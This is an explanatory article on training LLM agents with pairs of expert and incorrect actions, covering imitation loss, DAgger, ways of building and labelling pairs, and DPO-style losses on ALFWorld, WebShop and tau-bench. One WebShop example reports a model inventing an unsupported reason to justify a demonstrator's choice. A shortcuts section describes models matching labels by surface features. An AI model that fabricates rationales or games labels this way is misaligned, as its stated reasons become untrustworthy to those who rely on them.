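# Training LLM agents on contrastive pairs of correct and incorrect actions

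## Agents, trajectories and what imitation leaves out

An LLM agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing actions to an environment and reading the results. The environment may be a website, a code repository or a simulated house, and an action may be a click, a search or a command. Developers often turn a general-purpose model into a competent agent by training it to copy demonstrations, which are records of a person or a stronger model doing the task well. Contrastive training pairs a correct action from those records with an incorrect one that the agent might plausibly have taken at the same moment, and trains the model on the difference between them.

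Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, set out the usual notation. The agent receives the task as a prompt x. At turn t it issues an action aₜ, which may contain written reasoning as well as a command, and the environment returns an observation oₜ. The state sₜ is everything the agent can read when it chooses its next action: the prompt plus all the actions and observations so far. A trajectory is the whole sequence from the start of the task to its end. Long histories take a lot of compute to process, so some experimenters trim the state. For example, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, keep only the most recent observations and actions.

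A policy, written π(a | s), assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. For an LLM agent, the policy is the model, because a language model assigns a probability to any string of text.

An expert action is the action that a demonstration records at a given state, and training treats it as correct. Despite the name, its quality varies with the source of the demonstration. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists human annotators, strong models such as GPT-4, the agent's own exploration and teams of cooperating agents as sources of training trajectories. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses eight environments. Two came with optimal demonstrations and two with successful demonstrations that may be roundabout. The team had to synthesize demonstrations for the other four with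 the help of a language model.

### The imitation loss

Imitation learning (also "behaviour cloning" or "supervised fine-tuning") cuts the trajectories into N separate examples, each a state sᵢ with its expert action aᵢ. It then adjusts the model's weights θ to minimize

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the expert action, summed over all examples. An expert action with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss is zero only if the model gives every expert action a probability of 1.

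An action is a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so its log-probability is a sum with one term per token. Training therefore gets a signal at every token instead of a single pass or fail at the end of a long task, and needs no reward from the environment.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, imitation raised the success rate of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 25.0 to 80.5 percent on simulated household tasks and from zero to 47.3 percent on a simulated shopping site. With the same training, the model reached only 17.2 percent on a travel-planning test.

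An example from Zhang and colleagues illustrates what the loss leaves out. A customer on a shopping site wants a shirt and has a budget of $20. The expert clicks a blue shirt priced at $15. In the same state, the agent could also click a red shirt priced at $30.

Suppose two models both give the expert's click a probability of 0.6. One puts nearly all of the remaining 0.4 on the red shirt. The other spreads it over harmless actions, such as opening the next page of results, and gives the red shirt almost nothing. The second model is better at the task, but both have the same loss on this example, about 0.51. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the blue shirt lowers the total for all other actions. But the loss doesn't single out the red shirt as the action to make less likely, or connect the difference to the price.

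Liu and colleagues' main complaint against imitation is that each example shows what to do, but not which competing actions to reject or why they are worse. In a trace they print, an imitation-trained agent was asked for men's shirts under $50. It searched, clicked on an item, chose a colour and a size, and bought it for $55, scoring zero. A single trace picked by proponents of a rival method is no evidence of how often this happens, but it does show the type of error they have in mind. Each step looks like a step from a demonstration, yet the agent goes over the limit even though the price is on the page.

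In principle, more demonstrations would close this gap, since a model that matched the expert in every state would never click the red shirt. The complaint is therefore that the model learns too little from each demonstration, which matters because good demonstrations are expensive.

### Errors that compound

Demonstrations also include only states that the expert reached. An agent that has just made a mistake is in a different state, and the data may contain no example of what to do there. In another trace from Liu and colleagues, an agent in the simulated house tried to put a cloth in a cabinet and the action failed. It repeated the same command for more than 30 further steps, until the episode ended.

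*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement of how bad this can get. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the policy would make Tε mistakes on average in a task of T steps. In a sequential task, the expected number can be as high as T²ε. The agent may make its first mistake at any of the T steps, each with a chance of about ε, and that mistake can lead it into unfamiliar states where, at worst, it gets all the remaining steps wrong. With an error rate of 1 percent and 50 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 0.5 in the first case and up to 25 in the second.

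The ceiling is a worst case, and how close a task comes to it depends on whether the agent can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the agent itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of finishing the task with the expert back in charge. On the shopping site, an agent that has clicked the red shirt can return to the results in a step or so, which makes u small, but an agent that has bought the shirt cannot repair the mistake.

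Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The partly trained agent acts, and for each state it reaches, the expert supplies the action the expert would have taken. The next round of training uses the old and new examples together. The method requires an expert who will answer on demand.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the T² figure has given plain imitation too bad a name. The older analysis counts disagreements with the expert step by step. They analyse the logarithmic loss given above, which adds up over a whole trajectory, and use it to limit how far the learner's trajectories as a whole can stray from the expert's. The shortfall then grows only linearly with the number of steps, provided that:

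- the expert is deterministic, so that it always takes the same action in the same state;
- the learner is able to represent the expert's policy exactly;
- the learner uses one set of parameters for all steps.

Without further assumptions, querying the expert online cannot improve on this. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse once they put the total reward on a common scale.

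LLM agents meet the last of these conditions, but the other two look doubtful. Demonstrations often come from people or from models that sample their actions at random, and a student with a few billion parameters may be unable to match a much larger teacher.

<!-- Correction to the paragraph above: its second sentence should begin "The other two look doubtful: demonstrations often come from people ..." -->

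Foster and colleagues also show that quadratic growth can return when the expert acts at random. We therefore have to measure a real agent to know whether its errors compound.

Two groups have measured this drift in coding agents. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied two students, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the students and the expert 50 times each on ten software bugs, converted the history at every turn into a vector, and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30, and then kept rising. Random subsets of the expert's runs stayed close to one another. Ten bugs is a small sample, and a history that differs from the expert's doesn't necessarily contain worse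 decisions.

Li and colleagues examined the decisions more directly by comparing the token probabilities of a 4-billion-parameter student with its teacher's, in states the student had reached by itself. Under plain imitation, the divergence fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training went on. It stayed near 0.10 in a DAgger-style variant, where the student and teacher each took some of the turns and the teacher supplied the target action at every turn. With this variant, the student resolved 27.3 percent of the real GitHub issues in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 22.9 percent under plain imitation. For an 8-billion-parameter student, the figures were 29.8 and 23.4 percent. Both methods used the same teacher and form of loss, so the choice of states was probably the main cause of the difference.

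### One pair, three uses

DAgger changes the states in the training data, but its targets are still only correct actions. The agent's wrong action leads to a new state, but the agent is never trained to avoid that action. Adding the agent's own actions to the imitation data does not solve this, because the loss treats every target as correct. Lauffer and colleagues found this problem with trajectories that the student began and the expert finished. Training on only the expert's turns raised their 32-billion-parameter agent from 31.2 to 40.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Training on the student's turns as well raised it only to 31.8 percent, even though all of these trajectories ended in a successful fix.

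A wrong action is useful only if it is labeled as wrong. An action pair, which provides this label, consists of a state, the expert action at that state, and an alternative action that training treats as worse, usually sampled from the model as it was before this training. In the shirt example, the state contains the request, the $20 budget and the page of results. The expert action is clicking the $15 blue shirt, and the alternative is clicking the $30 red one.

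A preference loss, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of clicking the blue shirt relative to that of clicking the red one. Another method adds a reason to the training text before the expert's click, in this case that the red shirt is $10 over budget. A model that already has the right answer usually writes the reason. A third method rewards the model for choosing correctly. The model is given both clicks in random order, reasons in its own words, and earns the reward if it picks the blue shirt.

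All three methods single out the red shirt, which the imitation loss did not. They help less with compounding errors. The state in a pair normally comes from a demonstration, so the pair can teach an agent to avoid a mistake but teaches it little about recovering from one. Zhang and colleagues also execute the alternative actions and record what the environment returns, such as the error message that follows an invalid date on a flight-booking site. This extends the data one step beyond the expert's path, but still gives little guidance to an agent that is three steps off it.

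### The test environments

Six test environments recur in the experiments:

- **ALFWorld:** household tasks in a text simulation, such as cleaning a cloth and putting it in a cabinet.
- **WebShop:** a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that fits a written request.
- **ScienceWorld:** a text simulation of a laboratory where the agent carries out experiments in several steps.
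- **tau-bench:** customer-service cases in which the agent talks to a simulated customer, calls software tools and has to follow a policy document.
- **StableToolBench:** tasks that require calls to a large collection of online tools, with a simulated server standing in for services that change or go offline.
- **Mind2Web:** recorded human demonstrations on real websites, where the test is to predict the next recorded action.

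Scores from different environments are not directly comparable. ALFWorld and WebShop results are usually the percentage of tasks completed, while Liu and colleagues report ScienceWorld as an average score from 0 to 100 that gives credit for partial progress. The environments also differ in whether an experimenter can observe the result of a wrong action. WebShop shows the page for the red shirt to any agent that clicks on it, but Mind2Web's recordings contain only the pages the human demonstrator visited, so they don't show where a different click would have led.

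## How pairs of correct and incorrect actions are made and labelled

In the shirt example, a reader can check the label because the budget and both prices are on the page. A training set holds thousands of pairs, and people usually don't check each one, so labels are assigned by a rule that depends on where the two actions came from. The rule that takes the least work labels the demonstrated action correct and the other incorrect. Rules that take more work run both actions and compare how the task ends.

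### An expert action against a sample from the model

Usually, the experimenter asks the model for one or more actions at each state in the expert's demonstrations, discards any that match the expert's action, and labels the rest incorrect. Liu and colleagues use one alternative per state and discard only exact matches.

Making pairs this way takes little compute. The model writes a single action at each state and the environment doesn't have to run, so the recipe works even on Mind2Web's fixed recordings. Liu and colleagues also found that pairs sampled from an 8-billion-parameter model could train a 4-billion-parameter one, so the compute spent on one set of pairs can serve several models. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) reports training times for a 9-billion-parameter model on tau-bench. Compared with a step of plain imitation, a training step on pairs took 1.6 times as long and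 a step of reinforcement learning took 13.6 times as long, because each reinforcement learning step needed new conversations with the simulated customer.

Zhang and colleagues executed eight alternative actions at each of 21,031 expert states in ALFWorld, which added about 168,000 executions. They labelled the expert action correct whatever the environment returned, and used the results only as material for predictions and written reasons.

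### Siblings in a search tree

The label can also come from the task's outcome. Each pair in *Trial and Error* (2024) consists of two whole trajectories, an expert's run and the agent's failed attempt at the same task. Such labels are easy to obtain, but they don't show where the agent made its mistake.

To label single actions by outcome, the experimenter saves the environment at some state, tries several actions from that state, and lets the agent finish the task a few times after each one. The runs form a tree, and actions taken from the same state are called siblings. In a pair of siblings, the action whose continuations succeed more often is labelled correct and the other incorrect. This method requires an environment that can return to a saved state and a way to tell success from failure, but it doesn't require an expert.

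Comparing sibling actions by running several continuations from each takes a lot of compute and produces noisy labels. Five actions with four continuations each require 20 runs for a single state, and four continuations give only a rough estimate of how good an action is. If two siblings are equally good and the agent succeeds half the time after either one, their success counts will still differ 73 percent of the time, and the one with the lower count will be wrongly labelled incorrect. Requiring a gap of at least two successes reduces this to 29 percent, but also throws out real differences that are small.

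The label also depends on which agent continues the task after the action. An action that sets up a good plan may look bad because that agent is too weak to carry the plan out.

### Forced forks

In *Skill or Skip?*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an agent's choice, at each step, between calling a skill from a library and carrying on without it. Skills are prepared procedures for things like heating an object or placing a stock order. To make a pair, the experimenters copy the history up to some point, force one copy of the agent to call the skill and the other to skip it, and let both continue normally to the end of the task. A temporary prompt forces the choice. The training data contain the original prompt instead, so the instruction doesn't reveal the answer.

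The label follows from how the two branches end:

- If only one branch succeeds, the rule prefers that branch.
- If both succeed, it prefers the one with fewer steps after the fork.
- If both fail, the experimenters discard the fork.

The step count reveals wasted actions in runs that succeed. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a tomato on the microwave. It was already holding the tomato when it called the heating skill, although the task didn't mention heating. It then put the tomato on a countertop, called the skill twice more with nothing in its hands, and finished in 18 steps when about six would have been enough.

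Running both branches matters because harmful skill calls look sensible before they are run. Chen and colleagues compared 513 pairs of runs on the same tasks, one with skills available and one without. Skills improved the outcome in 13.5 percent of the pairs, worsened it in 8.4 percent and had no clear effect in 78.2 percent. On a standard measure of text similarity, the descriptions of the harmful skills matched the task about as well as those of the helpful ones (0.719 and 0.721). In one harmful case, a user wanted to buy 100 shares at $150. The skill looked up the live price of $227.16, the agent placed the order at that price, and the account didn't have enough money. Some of the differences between paired runs may be due to chance, since two runs with identical settings can also end differently.

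With so many choices that change nothing, most forks would be wasted if they went everywhere. Chen and colleagues therefore fork where the model is unsure what to write next. They measure this with the entropy of its next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. They compared this choice with two others on ALFWorld, training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data each time:

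| Where the forks go | Usable pairs per game | Pairs that favour calling the skill | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every skill call | 0.18 | 31.0% | 82.8% |
| Random positions | 0.68 | 15.7% | 80.5% |
| Uncertain positions | 0.57 | 24.1% | 82.8% |

Forking at every skill call took roughly three times as much sampling as forking at uncertain positions and gave the same result. Forking at uncertain positions did only slightly better than forking at random ones. The percentages are all consistent with a test set of 128 games, in which case the 2.3-point difference would be three games.

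After three rounds of collecting pairs and training on them, the model completed 86.7 percent of the ALFWorld tasks. It had completed 75.8 percent with skills but without this training, and 78.9 percent without skills. For the training, Chen and colleagues mixed the forks with pairs of successful and failed whole trajectories. After one round, training on the mixture gave 82.8 percent, compared with 75.0 percent with whole trajectories alone and 70.3 percent with forks at uncertain positions alone.

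Collecting the data for the three rounds took 11.7 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, and training took 2.7 hours. Fewer usable pairs are available as the agent improves. Few usable forks remained by the end of the third round, and a fourth round lowered success to 85.2 percent. The method also discards forks where both actions lead to failure, so the hardest states, which the agent can't yet solve, contribute no pairs.

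### Good steps in failed expert runs

Experimenters who collect demonstrations normally keep only the successful ones. For tau-bench, Zhang and colleagues had a high-performing Llama model attempt each of 495 training tasks four times. They kept one successful run per task and dropped the 43 tasks where every attempt failed. The dropped tasks were presumably among the hardest. A failed run may also contain a sound plan and many good steps before the mistake that made it fail.

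Restarting an agent from successive points in the failed run can recover those steps. If the agent can finish the task from the state after step 6 but never from the state after step 9, the first six steps left the task solvable, and something in steps 7 to 9 probably caused the failure. The first six steps can then serve as correct actions in the training data. Restarts can also produce a pair that reverses the usual labels, with the expert's harmful action as incorrect and the agent's own successful action from the same state as correct.

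The method requires many restarts, and its labels are rough. An agent may fail from a good position because it lacks the ability to finish the task. Step 3 may also have been useless even if the task is still solvable after step 6.

Successful runs have the opposite problem, because selection by the final result labels every action in them "expert", including any mistake the model later corrected. Zhang and colleagues took 5,239 expert actions from the 452 runs they kept for tau-bench.

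### When the expert action is no better

Liu and colleagues state that their labels assume the untrained model's actions are, on average, worse than the expert's. They point to the large gap in performance between the two, and report that most of the sampled alternatives are identifiably worse. This assumption is reasonable, but training uses the labels one pair at a time, and an average difference is weak evidence about any single pair.

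The assumption is safer in some environments than in others. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 50 percent of the familiar ALFWorld tasks when prompted to reason first, so many of its actions there must have been sound. It completed only about 16 percent on WebShop, but WebShop's demonstrations are weaker. When they prepared written reasons for that site, they kept only actions from runs that finished in fewer than 15 steps, because some of the recorded actions were poor. That left 6,235 examples out of 15,464 recorded actions. The filter removes long runs but keeps any bad clicks in short ones.

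Even a flawless demonstration records only one action at each step, when several may have been equally good. In an ALFWorld example from Zhang and colleagues, the agent has to put two books on the bed and is at a desk with three books on it. The expert takes book 3. Taking book 1 would have worked just as well, but if the model had proposed it, the standard recipe would have labelled it incorrect.

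Such a label can lead a model to make up a reason for it, as a WebShop example shows. The request is for blue wireless Bluetooth headphones under $130, and the product comes in "blue with ears" and "non-ears blue". The human demonstrator clicked the second. When asked to justify this, the model ruled out the first because it "may not be the desired style", although the request doesn't mention style.

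#### The same action in other words

Some alternative actions are the same as the expert action but written differently. For example, a tool call may list its arguments in another order or contain an extra space. A filter that removes only exact matches will leave this call in the data as an incorrect action. Training on that pair can teach the model only about formatting.

The remedy is to normalise both actions before comparing them. Chen and Yuille convert each sampled action into a tool and a set of arguments, put these into a standard form, and drop the sample if the tool and arguments both match the expert's. They also drop any sample they can't parse. If no samples remain, they skip the state for that round.

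Normalisation can't help when actions with different arguments are equally good, such as "take book 1" and "take book 3" when either book will do. It also works poorly on free text, since "blue shirt for men" and "men's blue shirt" are different strings for the same search. The sequence of steps causes a similar problem. A customer-service agent that must look up both a purchase and the refund policy can start with either, but the demonstration shows only one sequence.

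#### What ties do to the numbers

Suppose that after all this filtering, 10 percent of the alternatives are still as good as the expert action. A perfect judge of actions sees both candidates in each pair and picks the better one. It agrees with the label on the 90 percent of pairs where the expert action really is better. On the ties it can only guess, and agrees half the time:

0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95

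The perfect judge also disagrees with the label whenever the alternative is better than the expert action. If a share t of the alternatives tie with the expert action and a share b are better, the judge agrees with the label on a share 1 − t/2 − b of the pairs. If 10 percent were ties and 5 percent were better, it would agree on 90 percent.

In the first case, a score of 95 percent could therefore mean perfect judgement. A score of 99 percent on new pairs would be more worrying, because the model must be recognising the expert's actions by something other than their merit. Using this ceiling as a check requires first estimating t and b, by running a sample of the pairs to the end or reading through them.

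Adding more alternatives per state makes ties more likely. If each alternative has an independent 10 percent chance of being as good as the expert action, the chance of at least one tie is 19 percent with two alternatives, 34 percent with four and 57 percent with eight. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of alternatives when training a model on written comparisons between them and the expert action. Performance rose and then levelled off as the number increased, and the method worked best with about two to four alternatives.

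They give two explanations. Some of the added alternatives also led to success, which weakened the contrast, and current models have trouble reasoning about many actions and outcomes at once. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them. When the same team trained the model to predict the result of each action instead, adding more alternatives kept helping. That fits the first explanation, because predicting a result doesn't require labelling which action is better. It also fits the second, because the model predicts one result at a time.

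### Easy and hard alternatives

A model can learn little from some incorrect alternatives. For tau-bench, Zhang and colleagues hid the expert's tool from the model before asking it for alternatives, to avoid repeats and encourage exploration. In the example they print, the expert looked up a customer with a tool called `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. The model proposed `find_user_id_by_name_and_zip`, which doesn't exist, and got an error. This pair is labelled correctly, but a model can learn little from it beyond the tool's exact name. Hiding the tool also rules out a more instructive mistake, calling the right tool with the wrong order number.

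On WebShop, the same team kept some useless, empty and invalid actions, hoping to teach the model a sharper boundary between correct and incorrect actions. This may help while the model still makes such errors, but it helps little once the model has stopped making them.

Hard negatives are wrong actions that the model is likely to take. To find them, Chen and Yuille sample four candidate actions at each expert state, remove those equivalent to the expert action, and keep the one the current model considers most probable. They repeat the sampling over several rounds because the model's mistakes change as it learns. Liu and colleagues sample only once, from the untrained model, which suits their method because the comparison stage comes first in training.

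The actions to which a competent model gives the highest probability are also the ones most likely to be good. A model at the desk might give 45 percent probability to book 3, which the expert chose, 45 percent to book 1 and 10 percent to examining the desk again. If we draw one action and it differs from the expert's, it will be book 1 in 82 percent of cases. If we draw four and keep the most probable one that differs, the figure rises to 95 percent. Searching for a hard negative therefore makes it more likely that a good action is labelled as incorrect, and the problem should grow as training improves the model.

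Running both actions to the end would expose many of these false negatives, but the recipe would lose its main attraction, which is that it needs no environment. A compromise might be to run only the pairs where the model rates the two actions nearly equal.

### Shortcuts inside the pair

Even with correct labels, a model may learn a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label, instead of learning to judge actions. The simplest shortcut is position. If a prompt shows two candidates and the expert's is always first, a model can score 100 percent by choosing the first without reading either. Liu and colleagues put the candidates in random order, so each position holds the expert action half the time. Random ordering is unnecessary with a preference loss, which scores the two actions separately.

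Randomizing the order of the two actions doesn't remove differences in how they are written. If expert actions tend to be shorter, choosing the shorter one works in either order. Format can also reveal which action is the expert's, as when tool calls take one line in the demonstrations and several in the model's output. So can style, as when a human demonstrator types terse search queries and the model writes full sentences. ALFWorld's fixed commands leave little room for differences in style, but tau-bench's replies to customers leave a lot.

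A model can also recognize an incorrect action just because it is invalid. The prompt that Liu and colleagues use lists the admissible actions at the current state, so the model can rule out any alternative that isn't on the list. For ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues replace inadmissible proposals with random admissible actions. This removes the shortcut, though a random action may still be easy to recognize as incorrect.

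Another shortcut is to always choose the type of action that is most often correct. In the *Skill or Skip?* data, only 24.1 percent of the forks at uncertain positions favoured calling the skill. A model that always skipped would therefore agree with 76 percent of those labels, and with 84 percent at random positions, without looking at the state. On ALFWorld, skill calls fell from 2.55 to 0.44 per task after training, which is consistent with this shortcut, but two other results are evidence against it. Among the ALFWorld runs that still called a skill, success rose from 73.7 to 97.0 percent. On BFCL, a test of function calls over several turns, skill calls rose from 0.73 to 1.01 per task and success rose from 18.5 to 24.2 percent.

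#### Matched rendering and other remedies

Format is the easiest of these features to control. Chen and Yuille write both actions of a pair in the same format, and change the format from one update to the next. The same call may appear as a line of text in one update and as structured data in another, sometimes with the tools renamed throughout. They tested a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench in the original format and again with altered names, formats and other details. The alterations lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 85.5 percent with the full method, and from 88.5 to 75.3 percent when the model was trained without varied formats. This suggests that part of what the model learned without varied formats was tied to the format. The full method also varies formats during an imitation stage before training on the pairs, so the smaller drop may not be due entirely to the pairs.

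Matched rendering can't remove style differences from search queries or customer messages, because their wording is part of the action. For these, it helps if the correct and incorrect actions come from sources that write alike. A model already trained to imitate the demonstrations will write more like the expert, so its alternatives should differ less in style than an untrained model's. Search trees and forced forks reduce the difference further because the same model writes both actions. But when forks break ties by step count, the preferred branch is always the shorter one, so the two actions again differ consistently in length.

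A simple way to check for remaining shortcuts is to train a classifier to pick the expert's action from the two actions alone, without the task or history. It should do no better than chance on the red and blue shirts, because without the request there is no reason to prefer either click. A score well above 50 percent over the whole dataset means either that some surface feature reveals the expert's action, or that many of the alternatives would be bad in any state. Pairs with such alternatives are still correctly labelled, but they give the model little practice in judging whether an action suits the situation.

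## Preference losses on whole trajectories and on single steps

Most agent experiments use DPO as their preference loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for training models on human judgements of which of two answers is better.

### The DPO loss

For a state s with expert action a⁺ and alternative action a⁻, the loss is

L(θ) = − log σ( β [ log( π_θ(a⁺ | s) / π_ref(a⁺ | s) ) − log( π_θ(a⁻ | s) / π_ref(a⁻ | s) ) ] )

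- **π_θ** is the model in training.
- **π_ref** is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. For agents, this is usually the model after imitation learning.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- **β** is a positive constant. In the objective behind the loss, a larger β means a larger penalty for moving away from the reference model.

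Each log ratio measures how far the model has raised or lowered the probability of an action since training began. The margin is the expert's log ratio minus the alternative's. Before the first update the two models are identical, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693.

Suppose β is 0.1 and an update changes the log-probabilities as follows (a real update would usually be smaller):

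| Action | Reference model | Model after the update | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −2.0 (13.5%) | −1.6 (20.2%) | +0.4 |
| Alternative | −1.5 (22.3%) | −2.6 (7.4%) | −1.1 |

The margin is 0.4 − (−1.1) = 1.5. Multiplying by β gives 0.15, σ(0.15) is about 0.537, and the loss is −log 0.537, or about 0.621. The loss depends only on the margin, so it would be the same if the expert's log-probability had fallen by 0.1 and the alternative's by 1.6.

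The gradient raises the expert's log-probability and lowers the alternative's with equal weight, β × σ(−β × margin). This weight was 0.05 before the update and is 0.046 after it. At a margin of 20 it would be 0.012, so training concentrates on pairs that the model doesn't yet separate well. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

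The loss comes from a problem in reinforcement learning. Suppose each action has a reward r, and a judge prefers a⁺ to a⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. We want the policy with the highest expected reward, minus β times its divergence from the reference model. That policy is

π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp( r(s, a) / β ) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(s, a) = β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) + β log Z(s). Z(s) would be expensive to compute, but both actions start from the same state, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. What remains is the expression inside the DPO loss.

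### Whole trajectories

In 2024, *Trial and Error* applied this loss to entire runs. Its method, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), has five steps:

1. **Imitate.** The team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on expert trajectories from WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld.
2. **Explore.** The resulting agent attempted each training task once.
3. **Collect failures.** The team compared the final reward of each attempt with that of the expert's run, and dropped the pair if the rewards were equal.
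4. **Contrast.** DPO training raised the probability of the better run relative to the worse one.
5. **Repeat.** The improved agent explored again and became the new reference model.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so its log ratio is the sum of the log ratios at each turn. The sum excludes text from the environment because the agent didn't write it.

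The results below are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100. For the middle row, the team added the agent's own successful runs to the imitation data and used no failed runs.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation with own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
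| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The agent explored in both the second and third rows, so exploration alone doesn't explain ETO's advantage. The advantage was largest on new ScienceWorld tasks, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water.

ETO needs a competent agent to start from. When the team skipped imitation and built pairs from an untrained model's own runs on WebShop, the score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Training on the model's own successes instead raised the score to 48.4, and adding ETO after that brought it to 51.2. Additional rounds of ETO soon stopped helping. WebShop and ScienceWorld scores rose for two rounds and later declined. On ALFWorld only the first round helped, and the second left the agent worse than imitation alone. The team suspected overfitting, because every round used the same tasks and the same expert runs.

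### Good steps in failed runs

Credit assignment means working out which steps caused a run's result. ETO skips it and gives every action in the failed run the same weight.

A WebShop case from *Trial and Error* shows the consequence. The request was for a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for under $40. The imitation-trained agent searched, clicked on a suitable product and bought it without choosing the colour option, so it earned only half the reward. The ETO-trained agent searched and clicked identically but selected the colour option before buying, and earned the full reward.

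Suppose these two runs formed a training pair. The searches match word for word and start from the same state, so their log ratios cancel. The clicks' log ratios don't cancel, because the agents wrote different reasoning before them and the loss covers the reasoning as well as the command. Training would therefore lower the probability of the first agent's correct click because of a later mistake. In longer tasks even less cancels, since the same action taken after two different histories counts as two different examples.

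The preferred run in a pair can also contain bad steps. If that run were the ALFWorld one with three needless calls to the heating skill, training would raise the probability of all three calls.

Some of these errors average out over many pairs, because a sensible search appears in both successes and failures, while forgetting the colour appears mostly in failures. The trajectory label therefore carries information about single steps, but the model needs many pairs to extract it. *Trial and Error* lists as a limitation that ETO treats the agent as if it went wrong from the first step.

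### A correction for several turns

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) raises a mathematical objection to applying DPO to whole trajectories. Z(s) cancels in DPO because both actions start from the same state. Two trajectories usually pass through different states after they diverge, and each state has its own Z, so these terms no longer cancel if we assign rewards to single steps.

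ETO's derivation avoids this by treating the whole run as one long answer with a single reward, so each task has only one Z, which cancels. The derivation is exact if the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way. If the responses are partly random, the agent can't fully control which run it gets, and the formula for the best policy is only approximate.

Shi and colleagues changed the penalty. In place of divergence between action probabilities, their loss (DMPO) penalizes divergence between occupancy measures. An occupancy measure gives the discounted frequency with which an agent reaches each state and takes each action there. These frequencies sum to one over all states together, so a single constant Z covers every step. A longer trajectory would still contain more copies of log Z than a shorter one, so they also divide each trajectory's total by its discounted length.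 The result is the trajectory loss with a weight on the log ratio at each turn t:

φ(t, T) = γ^t · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

Here T is the number of turns, t counts from zero, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. For a three-turn shopping run with γ = 0.9, the search has weight 1, the click 0.63 and the purchase 0.30. Early actions get more weight because all later states depend on them. Even with γ very close to 1, the weights are 1, 0.67 and 0.33.

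These weights depend only on an action's position, so DMPO doesn't solve credit assignment. In the hair treatment example, the agent went wrong at the last step, which has the smallest weight. The weighting is more useful when failed runs end in long stretches of nonsense. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues used failed runs with repeated actions and meaningless words. DPO's performance dropped quickly as these runs got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable.

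They also compared the two losses on noisy pairs of this kind, using two 7-billion-parameter models and five test sets. DMPO was ahead in eight of the ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.5 points, but DPO had the largest lead, 4.1 points on familiar ALFWorld tasks. After they removed the noisy runs, DMPO showed a clear gain over ETO only on familiar ScienceWorld tasks, where it scored 72.4 and ETO 68.5. DMPO scored 61.7 and ETO 61.1 on new ScienceWorld tasks, and 70.1 and 69.8 on WebShop.

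*SDPO* (2025) argues that DMPO misapplies the Bradley–Terry model and doesn't justify dividing by length, and that ETO extended DPO to several turns without rigorous proof. Shi and colleagues themselves call their loss an approximation, because each state of a language agent contains the full history, which restricts the possible occupancy measures and may make the ideal one unattainable.

DMPO remains in use. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies it to pairs of whole runs on command-line tasks. Automatically generated checks score each run, and the higher-scoring run in each pair is preferred. The experiment tests whether these checks provide useful rewards and doesn't compare DMPO with other losses.

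### Continuations from a shared prefix

*Trial and Error* also reports an early attempt to train on single steps. The team gave the agent the first part of an expert run, let it choose the next action and finish the task, and labelled the chosen action by the final reward. On WebShop, training on pairs built from these labels with ETO's settings reduced the score to 8.3. With a learning rate ten times lower and a β of 0.5, the score reached 62.8, still slightly below imitation learning. A mixture of step and trajectory pairs gave 64.3, compared with 67.4 for trajectory pairs alone. The team suspected that inaccurate labels were the cause, since each label depended on the outcome of a single continuation.

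In *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the labels by running more continuations. To score a step, their method, IPR, has the imitation-trained agent try to complete the task from that point five times, with random sampling so that the attempts differ. The step's reward is the average final reward of these attempts.

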